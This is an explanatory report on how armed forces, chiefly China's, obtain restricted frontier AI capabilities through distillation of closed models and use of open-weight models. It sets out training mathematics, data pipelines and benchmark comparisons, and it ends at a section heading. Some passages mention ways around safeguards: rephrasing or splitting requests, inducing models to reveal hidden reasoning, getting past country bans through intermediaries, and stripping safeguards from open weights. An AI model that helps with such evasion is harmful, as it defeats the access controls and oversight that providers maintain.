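# How armed forces obtain restricted frontier AI capabilities through distillation and open-weight models

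## Restricted frontier models and the two ways around the restrictions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, summarise documents, answer scientific questions and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Several American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models closed, which means outsiders can send a model questions and receive its answers but never hold a copy of it. The companies also ban some countries and uses, and a closed model under such a ban is a restricted model.

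Armed forces barred by these restrictions from using frontier models can still obtain some of the models' capabilities. They can train their own model on text produced by a closed model, which is called distillation, or they can download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to copy. Neither method yields the restricted model itself, and observers disagree considerably about how close each one comes.

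### What a model consists of

Today's models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. A weight is a number that records the strength of the connection between two units. Training means running examples through the network, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, describes weights as the parameters that "encode the core capabilities of an AI model" in a study of how AI companies can guard them. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who has the weights, a description of how the units fit together (the architecture) and enough computing power can run the model.

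Developers train a model in phases. In pre-training, the model processes enormous quantities of text, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict the next token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. This gives it broad knowledge of language and facts. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it to imitate a smaller set of well-chosen examples, such as hard problems with good worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose results a program or another model can check, and the training procedure rewards the attempts that succeed, which makes successful strategies more likely. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that imitating good solutions first lets a model solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, which gives it more successes to learn from.

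Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's 2024 estimate. Anyone who can obtain a finished model without paying to develop it therefore saves most of the cost.

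The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes improvements since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computation when the model is in use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data. Post-training uses worked examples and graded attempts, both of which a strong existing model can supply.

### Querying a closed model and holding an open one

A customer of a closed model usually reaches it through an API, the interface through which the customer's software sends questions and receives answers. The weights stay on machines that the provider or a cloud company controls. The operator of those machines can see which account is asking, what it asks and how often. It can refuse a question, close an account or withdraw the model. (The operator is not always the developer. CNAS points out that when customers use Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's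 cloud service, the requests go to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of them.)

Someone who holds the weights faces none of these restrictions. RAND considers it "eminently feasible" for such a holder to abuse a model without restrictions or monitoring, given the architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND was discussing stolen weights, but the same applies to published weights, for which the developer also supplies the architecture. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors the places where they run. The report also describes their benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources, which are a large part of why developers keep releasing them.

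*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier. Developers decide with each release whether to publish the weights, and they change their minds. The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, but Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that the company had released the latest version of its flagship model without the weights.

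### The layers of restriction

Keeping the weights secret is the most basic protection of a closed model. The other protections would do little without it, because a company that loses control of its weights can no longer decide who uses them.

Developers also restrict access by country. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran cannot use Anthropic's commercial services, and OpenAI does not offer its products in China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Anthropic tightened its ban in September 2025 because companies from barred countries had kept reaching its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any organisation, wherever it operates, that is controlled by owners in a barred country, including any that is more than half owned by companies from such a country.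 Anthropic gave military use as one of its reasons, saying that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that their products could end up serving the armed forces.

Providers can enforce such a ban only if they know who their customers are, so they check identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks users for a physical, government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, when they want certain capabilities or as part of a routine check. According to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI has required organisations since April 2025 to verify themselves with an identity document before using its advanced models through the API, and each document can verify only one organisation in 90 days.

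Customers who accept Anthropic's *Commercial terms* also agree to follow a usage policy and a list of supported countries. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms restrict doing so without permission. These clauses constrain only people who care about breaching them or who are within a court's jurisdiction.

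Safeguards act on the content of a request and include refusals trained into the model, filters on questions and answers, and monitoring for suspicious patterns. They have improved, but users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company may also restrict who can use its most sensitive systems. Ding and Anderson note that Anthropic has given Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

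Export controls on chips make it harder to build rival models, but they do not protect any particular model. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it issued a rule aimed at those who get around the ban by renting the same chips in a third country. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

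### Distillation and open release

Distillation needs only a model's answers, which the provider cannot keep secret because it sells them. A developer sends a closed model (the teacher) a large number of questions and uses the answers as training examples for a second model (the student). The choice of questions determines which skills the student learns. Distillation does not require the teacher's weights, so American companies' heavy investment in protecting weights from theft does not stop it, as CNAS stresses. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the teacher's terms of use or access rules, and American agencies and companies then call it "adversarial distillation". A military institute in a barred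 country has to get past the country ban and the identity checks before it can send any questions, usually with the help of an intermediary. Once it has trained a student on the answers, it owns that student outright. Anthropic thinks the student is unlikely to retain the teacher's safeguards. The student also lacks much of the teacher's ability, and according to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

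When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, fine-tune it on private data and keep it indefinitely. Users get the complete model and don't have to extract its capabilities through distillation. Country bans and identity checks can't control copies already in circulation. A licence may still forbid military use, but the developer can't see how the model is used on other people's machines. The best open models still lack some capabilities of the best closed ones, and are several months behind if the Singapore estimate is right. That gap may matter a great deal in a field such as cyber operations, where a new closed model can be the first to manage a dangerous task, but hardly at all for translating documents.

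Developers often combine the two methods. A distiller needs a student model to train, and building one from scratch would bring back most of the expense that distillation avoids. An open-weight model is the natural choice, and the Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed show Alibaba's Qwen models being used as students.

Distillation and downloading open weights differ technically from stealing weights, because neither involves taking a file that its owner was trying to keep secret. A thief who breaks into a company's systems or recruits one of its employees gets the exact model, which is the danger RAND's study addresses. CNAS also treats distillation as distinct from industrial espionage and chip smuggling. Politicians tend to blur these distinctions. A bill in the US Congress against unauthorised distillation is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and Treasury Secretary Scott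 Bessent wrote in July 2026 of distillation that can "cross the line into IP theft". Distillation is not in itself illegal, Reuters notes, and the point at which particular campaigns become illegal is still disputed.

### Why armed forces want models they can run themselves

An armed force that could buy access to a closed model would still have reasons to want one on its own machines, most obviously secrecy. Every question sent to an API goes to somebody else's computers, and in military work the question may itself be classified, since it can contain source code, an intelligence report or part of a plan. Eduardo Baptista, who reviewed Chinese military research for Reuters in July 2026, found a paper in which researchers from a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, judged third-party models unsuitable for classified information and wanted a model that could run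 entirely inside Chinese military networks.

Military users can also have trouble connecting to an outside API. Networks that carry classified material commonly have no link to the public internet, and in the field a link may fail. A drone whose communications the enemy has cut can only analyse its video on board, and Baptista describes work at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on shrinking an image-processing model for that purpose. The project is good evidence that the PLA wants small local models, but Baptista does not report that it used an American teacher model, and it provides no evidence that the PLA got this model from a restricted source.

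Using an outside model also makes armed forces dependent on its provider, which can refuse a request, suspend an account or tighten its terms, as Anthropic did for Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. A commander who relies on such a model for planning or cyber work could lose it at the start of a war, when he would need it most. Nobody can withdraw weights already on military servers, and no outside filter screens the prompts soldiers enter.

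Any armed force, including the American one, would care about secrecy and connectivity. Fear of being cut off is strongest among forces whose governments the providers regard as adversaries. All of them accept a weaker model in exchange for independence, because a local copy stays the same until somebody trains or downloads a better one. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation amounts to "transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system", and that it does not make anyone independent of frontier AI.

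### Military users, and why most of the evidence is Chinese

A military user here means an armed force, one of its research institutes, or a firm or university that works for it. The National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences clearly qualify because they belong to the PLA. The North University of China is a less clear case. Baptista describes it as having close links to the country's weapons industry, but the project he reports from there concerned social media monitoring and content moderation, which a civilian agency might want just as much. An author's affiliation often doesn't show whom the work was for. Commercial developers such as DeepSeek are not military users merely because the PLA adopts their models, though that adoption is an indirect path from American models to Chinese forces.

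Most public evidence concerns China, partly because both methods are attractive there: the country has a large AI industry, little legitimate access to the leading American models and a shortage of advanced chips. It is also partly because Chinese military researchers publish papers and file patents, which American analysts and journalists search. Baptista's review covered more than 80 papers and patents and drew on research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation whose fellow Sunny Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters' later review covered more than 300 documents, including corporate disclosures and recruitment notices. Comparable searches of Russian, Iranian or North Korean military research are hard to find, so the scarcity of known cases from those countries is weak evidence that their forces do not use these methods.

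The Chinese papers are also biased, because they cover only what researchers tried and chose to publish. That may differ from what units in the field use, and the most sensitive work is presumably never published. The other main evidence comes from American developers who have examined the traffic on their own services. It concerns commercial Chinese laboratories more than the military, and the developers compete with the laboratories they accuse. China's government rejects the accusations and argues that American firms have done similar things.

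## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

To distil a model, a developer chooses a set of tasks, collects the teacher model's answers, discards the bad ones, trains the student model on the rest and tests it. How much the student gains from each answer depends on what the teacher's owner reveals, which can range from the probability of every word the teacher might have written to only the finished text. Outsiders who query a closed model usually get only the text. The older method uses the probabilities, and it shows most clearly why the training works and what a developer with only the text lacks.

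### Learning from probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and standard form. The three worked at Google, where the most accurate systems often averaged the predictions of many networks and needed too much computation to serve large numbers of users. They argued that a model's knowledge can be seen as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a small network can learn by imitating a large one. People tend to identify that knowledge with the model's weights, they wrote, which makes it hard to imagine moving it into a network of a different shape.

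A network that classifies pictures gives every possible label a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The index i stands for one label, zᵢ is the teacher's score for it (its logit, which may be any number) and pᵢ is the resulting probability. The exponential function exp makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum Σⱼ over all the labels makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it shrinks the differences between scores, which spreads the probability more evenly. In a language model, the labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the model computes new probabilities for each token it generates.

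The probabilities a teacher gives to the wrong labels are useful for training a student. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture to which the teacher assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. A student could not learn from the bare label "cat" that the picture looks more like a fox than a rabbit. When the teacher is very confident, the probabilities of the wrong labels are tiny, but a higher temperature increases them. Hinton and colleagues mention a handwritten 2 with a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. At temperature 20, ignoring the other digits, these become about 0.27 and 0.19, large enough to influence the student's training.

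The student computes its own probabilities qᵢ with the same formula and the same temperature. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when teacher and student agree exactly and positive otherwise. Because ln is the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. (Hinton and colleagues used the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ. It exceeds the divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so the same student minimises both.) Where the developer also knows the correct label k, a second term rewards the student for predicting it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the combined loss in a form equivalent to this:

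L = α T² D(p‖q) + (1 − α)(−ln qₖ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's weight relative to the correct labels, and the second term uses the student's probability at temperature 1. The factor T² keeps the teacher's influence from fading as the temperature rises. Without it, the teacher's term would change each of the student's scores in proportion to (pᵢ − qᵢ)/T, and at high temperatures pᵢ − qᵢ itself shrinks roughly as 1/T. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct labels than on the teacher.

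"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. When the student also had to match the large network's probabilities at temperature 20, it made 74. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test after its general bias towards answering "3" was raised. The size of that increase was chosen to give the best results on the test itself, so the figure is probably slightly too high. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits. It could not have learned this from the labels, because none of them was "3".

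### Learning from text alone

Engineers call distillation white-box when they have the teacher's probabilities or internal workings, and black-box when they have only its text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) classes distillation from closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as black-box. Developers have given less access as models have improved. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, pointed out that anyone could compute all the scores OpenAI's GPT-2 assigned to possible next tokens, because its weights were public. An early interface to GPT-3 returned the probability of each token in the answer, while the chat interface to GPT-4 returned only the answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, developers still withhold the scores of most frontier models.

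A developer who has only the teacher's text outputs treats its answers as if they were correct and trains the student to make them more likely. This is ordinary fine-tuning, with answers written by a model instead of a person. For a question x and a teacher's answer y, the loss is −ln q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability the student gives to the whole answer. That probability is the product of the student's probabilities for each token, given the question and the tokens before it. *SODA* (2026), a paper on black-box methods, describes this method as the standard baseline and notes that the loss covers only the answer's tokens, so the student does not learn to write the questions.

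Training on sampled answers works because the teacher produces its answers in proportion to its own probabilities. If it gives answer y to question x with probability p(y|x), then over many samples y makes up about that share of the answers, and the average loss approaches −Σ p(y|x) ln q(y|x), summed over all possible answers. This is again the cross-entropy, now over complete answers. In expectation, the student therefore minimises the same kind of divergence as before (at temperature 1), without access to the teacher's probabilities.

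*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced this approach for machine translation. Kim and Rush noted that random sampling would work, but they used the single translation that a search found to be the teacher's most probable. The student therefore learns that translation and loses the range of alternatives. For German–English, this translation accounted for only about 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability, yet students trained on such translations did well.

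Sampling has a cost, which a small example makes visible. Suppose three words could come next in a sentence, and the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

A student trained on all three probabilities gets the right correction at once, whereas the correction from one sampled word depends on which word came up. The table gives the correction for each of the student's scores (the target probability minus the student's own, at temperature 1).

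| What the student trains on | How often | Push on word 1 | Push on word 2 | Push on word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | always | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Word 1, sampled | 70% | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Word 2, sampled | 20% | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Word 3, sampled | 10% | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

The last three rows, weighted by how often they occur, average out to the first. But three times in ten, the sample lowers the student's probability for word 1, which is already too low. The figure of 0.085 nats is also the average evidence that one sampled word provides for the teacher's probabilities over the student's, so it takes about 35 words to reach odds of 20 to 1. Estimating the teacher's 0.7 to within roughly 0.01 takes about 2,100 words, whereas one reply would be enough if the teacher published its probabilities.

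Zhao and Zhu proved a general version. For |S| different questions, |A| possible answers to each, and n samples, the student's worst-case error shrinks in proportion to √(|S||A|/n) with text alone and |S|/n with full probabilities. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many samples with text alone, but only ten times as many with full probabilities.

The disadvantage is probably smaller for real language models than these rates suggest. The proof treats every question separately, whereas a neural network applies what it learns from one question to similar ones. Zhao and Zhu also show that the disadvantage nearly disappears when the teacher almost always gives the same answer, because a sample then reveals most of what there is to know. In computer programs and calculations, the next token is often close to certain once the first half of a line is written.

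A second weakness, unrelated to the number of samples, is that the student is trained to predict each token from the teacher's preceding text, but in use it has to continue its own. Fang and colleagues explain that an early error puts the student in a context that was absent from its training, where further errors become more likely. One remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text itself and learns from the teacher's feedback on it.

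### The steps in practice

The questions need to be hard enough to teach the student something and varied enough to cover the skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that makes its research questions progressively harder until a frontier model with web access fails to answer them. Variety is harder to get, because sampling a model at a higher temperature makes its text more diverse but also more often wrong.

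Collecting the answers is routine programming. *StatLLaMA* (2026), an academic project to build a language model specialised in statistics, sent questions to a teacher through its API and stored the question-and-answer pairs as training data. The documents that Reuters reviewed describe companies in China writing software to automate this work, and specialist workers preparing the material. A developer can reuse the stored answers to train later students, even after losing access to the teacher.

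Filtering often matters as much as the amount of data. Van Duijn and colleagues list the usual steps, which include removing near-duplicates, discarding incoherent text, checking the format and having another model score what remains. To check correctness, the developer can use a program that tests the answer against fixed rules, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The student then learns to imitate only the outputs that passed the checks, which is usually an improvement because some of the teacher's mistakes have been removed. Filtering works less well for essays or military assessments, where there may be no reliable way to check whether an answer is right.

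The developer then trains the student and tests it on problems it hasn't seen. This is the most direct way to check the quality of the data, but it is expensive because each check requires a complete training run. Fang and colleagues distinguish three measures: how closely the student's probabilities match the teacher's, how often its answers are right, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A developer who has only the teacher's text can't measure the first directly. The third is easy to overlook, but a student can be as accurate as its teacher while being far more confident in its mistakes.

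Distillation can also make test scores misleading. The teacher may have memorised well-known test problems from the internet and may reproduce them, lightly reworded, when prompted for training examples. The student is then unintentionally trained on the test. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that searching for exact copies doesn't detect these reworded problems. Any published score for a distilled model is therefore somewhat suspect if the test was public when the teacher was trained.

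### Four uses of a stronger model

Collecting answers is only one way of getting training material out of a closed model. CNAS distinguishes four, which serve different phases of training.

| Use | What the developer sends | What comes back | Training phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | A description of the tasks or text wanted | New tasks, scenarios and demonstrations | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
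| Reasoning traces | Hard problems | Worked steps leading to an answer | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Data cleaning | Existing training examples | Decisions on what to discard, or corrected versions | Preparation for pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Grading (reward modelling) | A problem and the student's attempt | A judgement of whether the attempt succeeded | Reinforcement learning |

Developers want synthetic data because the supply of good text on the internet is finite and the best private collections are not for sale. A training example for a chatbot may need only a question and an answer. For a model that uses tools, the generator has to invent a user's request, a description of the tool, the command that calls it, the tool's output and a final answer that fits the output. A checking program then discards inconsistent examples. Relying too heavily on synthetic data can cause model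 collapse, in which rare facts and unusual phrasings gradually disappear as developers train successive generations of models on machine-written text. The standard precaution, according to van Duijn and colleagues, is to keep human-written text in the training data.

In data cleaning, the stronger model judges text that other people wrote, such as by identifying which solutions contain a subtle error. The student benefits from these judgements but may never train on text the stronger model wrote, so it probably picks up little of that model's style. Someone looking for distillation by comparing how the two models write could easily miss it.

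Data cleaning and grading both require the developer to send the provider its own material, either the training examples or the student's attempts. A military institute that wanted help with classified documents would have to disclose them to a foreign company, and avoiding such disclosure is much of the reason it wanted a local model. Synthetic data mostly avoids this problem, because the institute can ask for invented examples of a similar kind without sharing the real documents.

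In grading, the stronger model supplies the judgments that determine the rewards in reinforcement learning. Some problems don't need a capable grader. CNAS contrasts checking that 1 + 2 = 3, which a simple program can do, with judging whether a large program still has all its interlocking features after being converted into another programming language, which only a strong model could attempt.

Since the student learns from its own attempts, grading avoids the mismatch between the teacher's text and the student's own. It also doesn't tie the student to the teacher's way of solving a problem. But a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information about a whole attempt, whereas a worked solution corrects the student at every token. Grading therefore takes many attempts, and many queries if the closed model judges each one. A developer can reduce the number of queries by training a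 separate grader, called a reward model, on a set of collected judgements. *StatLLaMA* mentions data collected from a teacher as a source of supervision for reward models. Errors by either grader harm the student, because it learns to produce whatever gets a good mark.

A weak student model avoids much trial and error if it imitates good solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares the student to a pupil with a tutor, who learns faster than someone working alone. American frontier developers have no stronger model to learn from, and the same article reports that they now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. Someone who distils their models gets solutions produced by that computation without having to run the failed attempts.

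### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

A reasoning trace is especially valuable because different methods can produce the same answer. Suppose a student has to learn an unknown operation on two numbers, and the example is 2 and 2, with the answer 4. The operation could be addition, multiplication or raising to a power. If the example also includes the working, "start at 2 and count up two to 3, then 4", only addition fits. *CoT Information* (2025) formalizes this with a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the examples so far. Different rules can give the same answers through different steps, so when the steps are informative, each example eliminates more of the wrong rules and the learner needs fewer examples.

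*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) uses the analogy of learning mathematics from a master, either from finished results alone or by also watching how the master reaches them. How much watching helps depends on the problem, but *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves an upper limit on the advantage. If a learner that sees the model's intermediate tokens as well as its answers needs m examples to reach an error of ε/24, a learner that sees only the answers can reach the looser error ε with at most (40M/ε)(1 + m) examples, where M is the number of tokens the model generates, up to and including the answer.

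For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.1, the factor 40M/ε is 400,000. This is a worst-case guarantee for a simplified model of learning, not an estimate of what traces are worth in practice. The ceiling rises in proportion to the length of the reasoning, so traces could matter most for long, difficult problems, the kind people want frontier models for.

Training on the teacher's working also gives the student more to learn from. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, only one or two tokens long, while the working may run to thousands. A student that has learned to write out intermediate steps will also do so in use, and each step can then build on the last. Fang and colleagues say this breaks one difficult leap into smaller, less ambiguous steps, which helps smaller models in particular.

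Traces can be long-winded, contain mistakes or reflect the teacher's peculiar style, and a student that copies them exactly can learn to imitate the style without learning the reasoning. Researchers have tried collecting several traces for each problem and favouring answers that agree, or giving more weight to the tokens that carry the important steps. Some grade the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

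CNAS reports that many American developers hide their closed models' reasoning traces to make distillation harder, although users have sometimes induced models to reveal them. Without the trace, a distiller can still train on any explanation in the model's visible answer. That explanation may be much shorter than the original reasoning, and it may leave out the false starts and corrections from which a student model could learn to recover from mistakes.

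### Ordinary distillation

Most distillation is everyday engineering. Hinton and colleagues distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one, which kept more than 80 per cent of the gain in classification accuracy from averaging the ten. Fang and colleagues describe a distilled model that predicts where in a cell a protein is found. It is 150 times smaller than the larger of its two teachers and somewhat less accurate (0.75, against 0.81 and 0.80 for the teachers), but a laboratory without expensive computers can run it. Similar distilled models mark school science and mathematics answers on modest hardware.

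CNAS gives several examples of legitimate distillation. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller open-weight versions. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models for their own purposes. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, used distillation to develop its open-weight model Olmo 3. American developers may also train their models on the outputs of Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a claim by the South China Morning Post that the American company Thinking Machines used other models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

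The training procedure is the same whether or not the teacher's owner has agreed to it. CNAS calls distillation "adversarial" when access to an American system is unauthorised and the student is intended for a foreign adversary or someone under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that broke OpenAI's terms to train a rival would fall outside that definition, though its distillation would still be unauthorised. US Commerce Department officials complained about the practice at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. Their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, according to a US official cited by Reuters. Distillation is a standard technique, but the American complaint was about developers collecting output from leading American models, sometimes in ways that Washington considered theft.

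## How much of the teacher's ability the student acquires

Experiments on distillation have produced very different results. In 2023, student models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but almost none of its skill. Two years later, small models trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces nearly matched it in competition mathematics. The later students knew far more before distillation, and they learned from worked solutions to problems much like those in the test. An armed force may lack one or both of these advantages, depending on the capability it wants to copy.

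### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

Several groups claimed in 2023 that cheap copies of ChatGPT had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of conversation with ChatGPT. They didn't need OpenAI's API for this, because users had already posted the conversations online. About 70 paid raters then did a blind comparison of the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new questions, and judged roughly 70 per cent of the copies' answers to be at least as good.

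On tests of general knowledge, programming and factual questions with known answers, however, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT data didn't help, but starting from a larger model did. The training mainly changed the copies' style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the starting model also used a list 13 per cent of the time, the most heavily trained copy did so 81 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, did so 83 per cent of the time. The copies also adopted a confident tone, which raters without expert knowledge mistook for accuracy.

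The students did better in a smaller experiment in the same study. To train them to answer short factual questions like those in the Natural Questions test, Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten sample questions with answers and had it generate 6,000 more. They then trained the students on those alone. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on the test.

| Training data from ChatGPT | 7B student | 13B student |
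|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

The narrow examples closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13B model and ChatGPT, but only 5 of the 14 points for the 7B model. Some of the improvement may come from format, because the test gives credit only for exact matches. A student trained to give short answers has an advantage over one trained to chat, even if both have learned the same facts. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational style was lowering the broad copies' scores.

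"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that pre-training supplies most of a model's ability and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use abilities it already has. The study's ChatGPT data amounted to perhaps a thousandth of the data used in pre-training, too little to fill large gaps in knowledge. Fine-tuning on this data could even do harm, since training a student to state facts it has never encountered may teach it to guess. The paper advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of imitating closed ones. Developers have since published much stronger base models, which also give distillers much better students to start from.

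### Students of DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reasoning model that has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then used R1's outputs, including the reasoning traces, to fine-tune several smaller open-weight models, one of which was a model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. The fine-tuning set held 800,000 examples, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), which takes the figure from the documentation of one of the smaller models.

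DeepSeek also trained a control. It took a Qwen model of the same size and gave it reinforcement learning alone, with nothing from R1. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, the teacher got 79.8 per cent of the problems right, the 32B student 72.6 and the control 47. Learning from R1 was therefore worth about 26 points more than the trial and error DeepSeek gave the control. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) puts the original Qwen model at 16.8, which means that the student covered nearly nine-tenths of the distance to its teacher. (That fraction is approximate, because different groups measured the scores and the contest has only 30 problems.)

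The size of distillation's advantage depends on how good the reinforcement learning it is compared with is. *DAPO* (2025) describes an improved method that brought the same Qwen model to a score of 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's control. Without the improvements, the model reached only 30, so DeepSeek's control was evidently not weak, though a stronger one was possible. In a comparison in *DeepDistill* (2025), Alibaba's QwQ-32B, listed as a reinforcement-learning model, scores 79.5, matching R1 at a fraction of its size. The comparison isn't controlled, since Alibaba may have changed the model considerably before the reinforcement learning began, but it shows that a capable developer can get a 32B model to R1's level in mathematics by a route other than DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

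Distillation can work with few examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* describes a 32B student that scored 61.2 on AIME 2024 after training on only 920 of R1's solutions. Three models of the same size, trained by reinforcement learning alone on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored at most 50.6. The 920 problems included some from earlier years of the same contest, which probably helped.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 |
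|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | Mostly reinforcement learning | 79.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Listed as reinforcement learning | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6 |
| 32B student in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* | 920 examples from R1 | 61.2 |
| 32B model in *DAPO* | Reinforcement learning alone | 50 |
| DeepSeek's 32B control | Reinforcement learning alone | 47 |
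| Qwen2.5-32B | Pre-training only | 16.8 |

The student could gain so much from only 920 examples because it already had part of the ability. Before training on R1's solutions, the Qwen model solved 46.9 per cent of the problems at least once in eight attempts, nearly three times its score on single attempts. The training made this ability much more reliable and also extended it, raising the share solved within eight attempts to 82.7 per cent. A base model trained on little mathematics would presumably have gained far less from the same examples.

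Leaked AIME problems in the training data are unlikely to be the main reason students did well, because DeepSeek's 7B student did almost as well on AIME problems written after it was trained. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that it scored 46.5 on AIME 2024 and 43.1 on AIME 2026. It averaged 33.7 across eight sets of contest problems, several of them from after its release in January 2025. The mathematics model DeepSeek built it from averaged 0.8, and an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size averaged 6.9.

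Knowledge carried over much less well than mathematical method. A trace can show how to work through a problem, but it contains only the facts that come up along the way. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's 32B student scored 62.1, against 71.5 for its teacher, R1. *DeepDistill* reports a 72B student that came within a point of R1 on AIME 2024 but was almost six points behind on the science questions. The clearest failure was on *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), which asks for facts about programming. R1 scored 48.2 and its 32B student 32.8, below the 36.7 of an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size that was not trained on R1's outputs.

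### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

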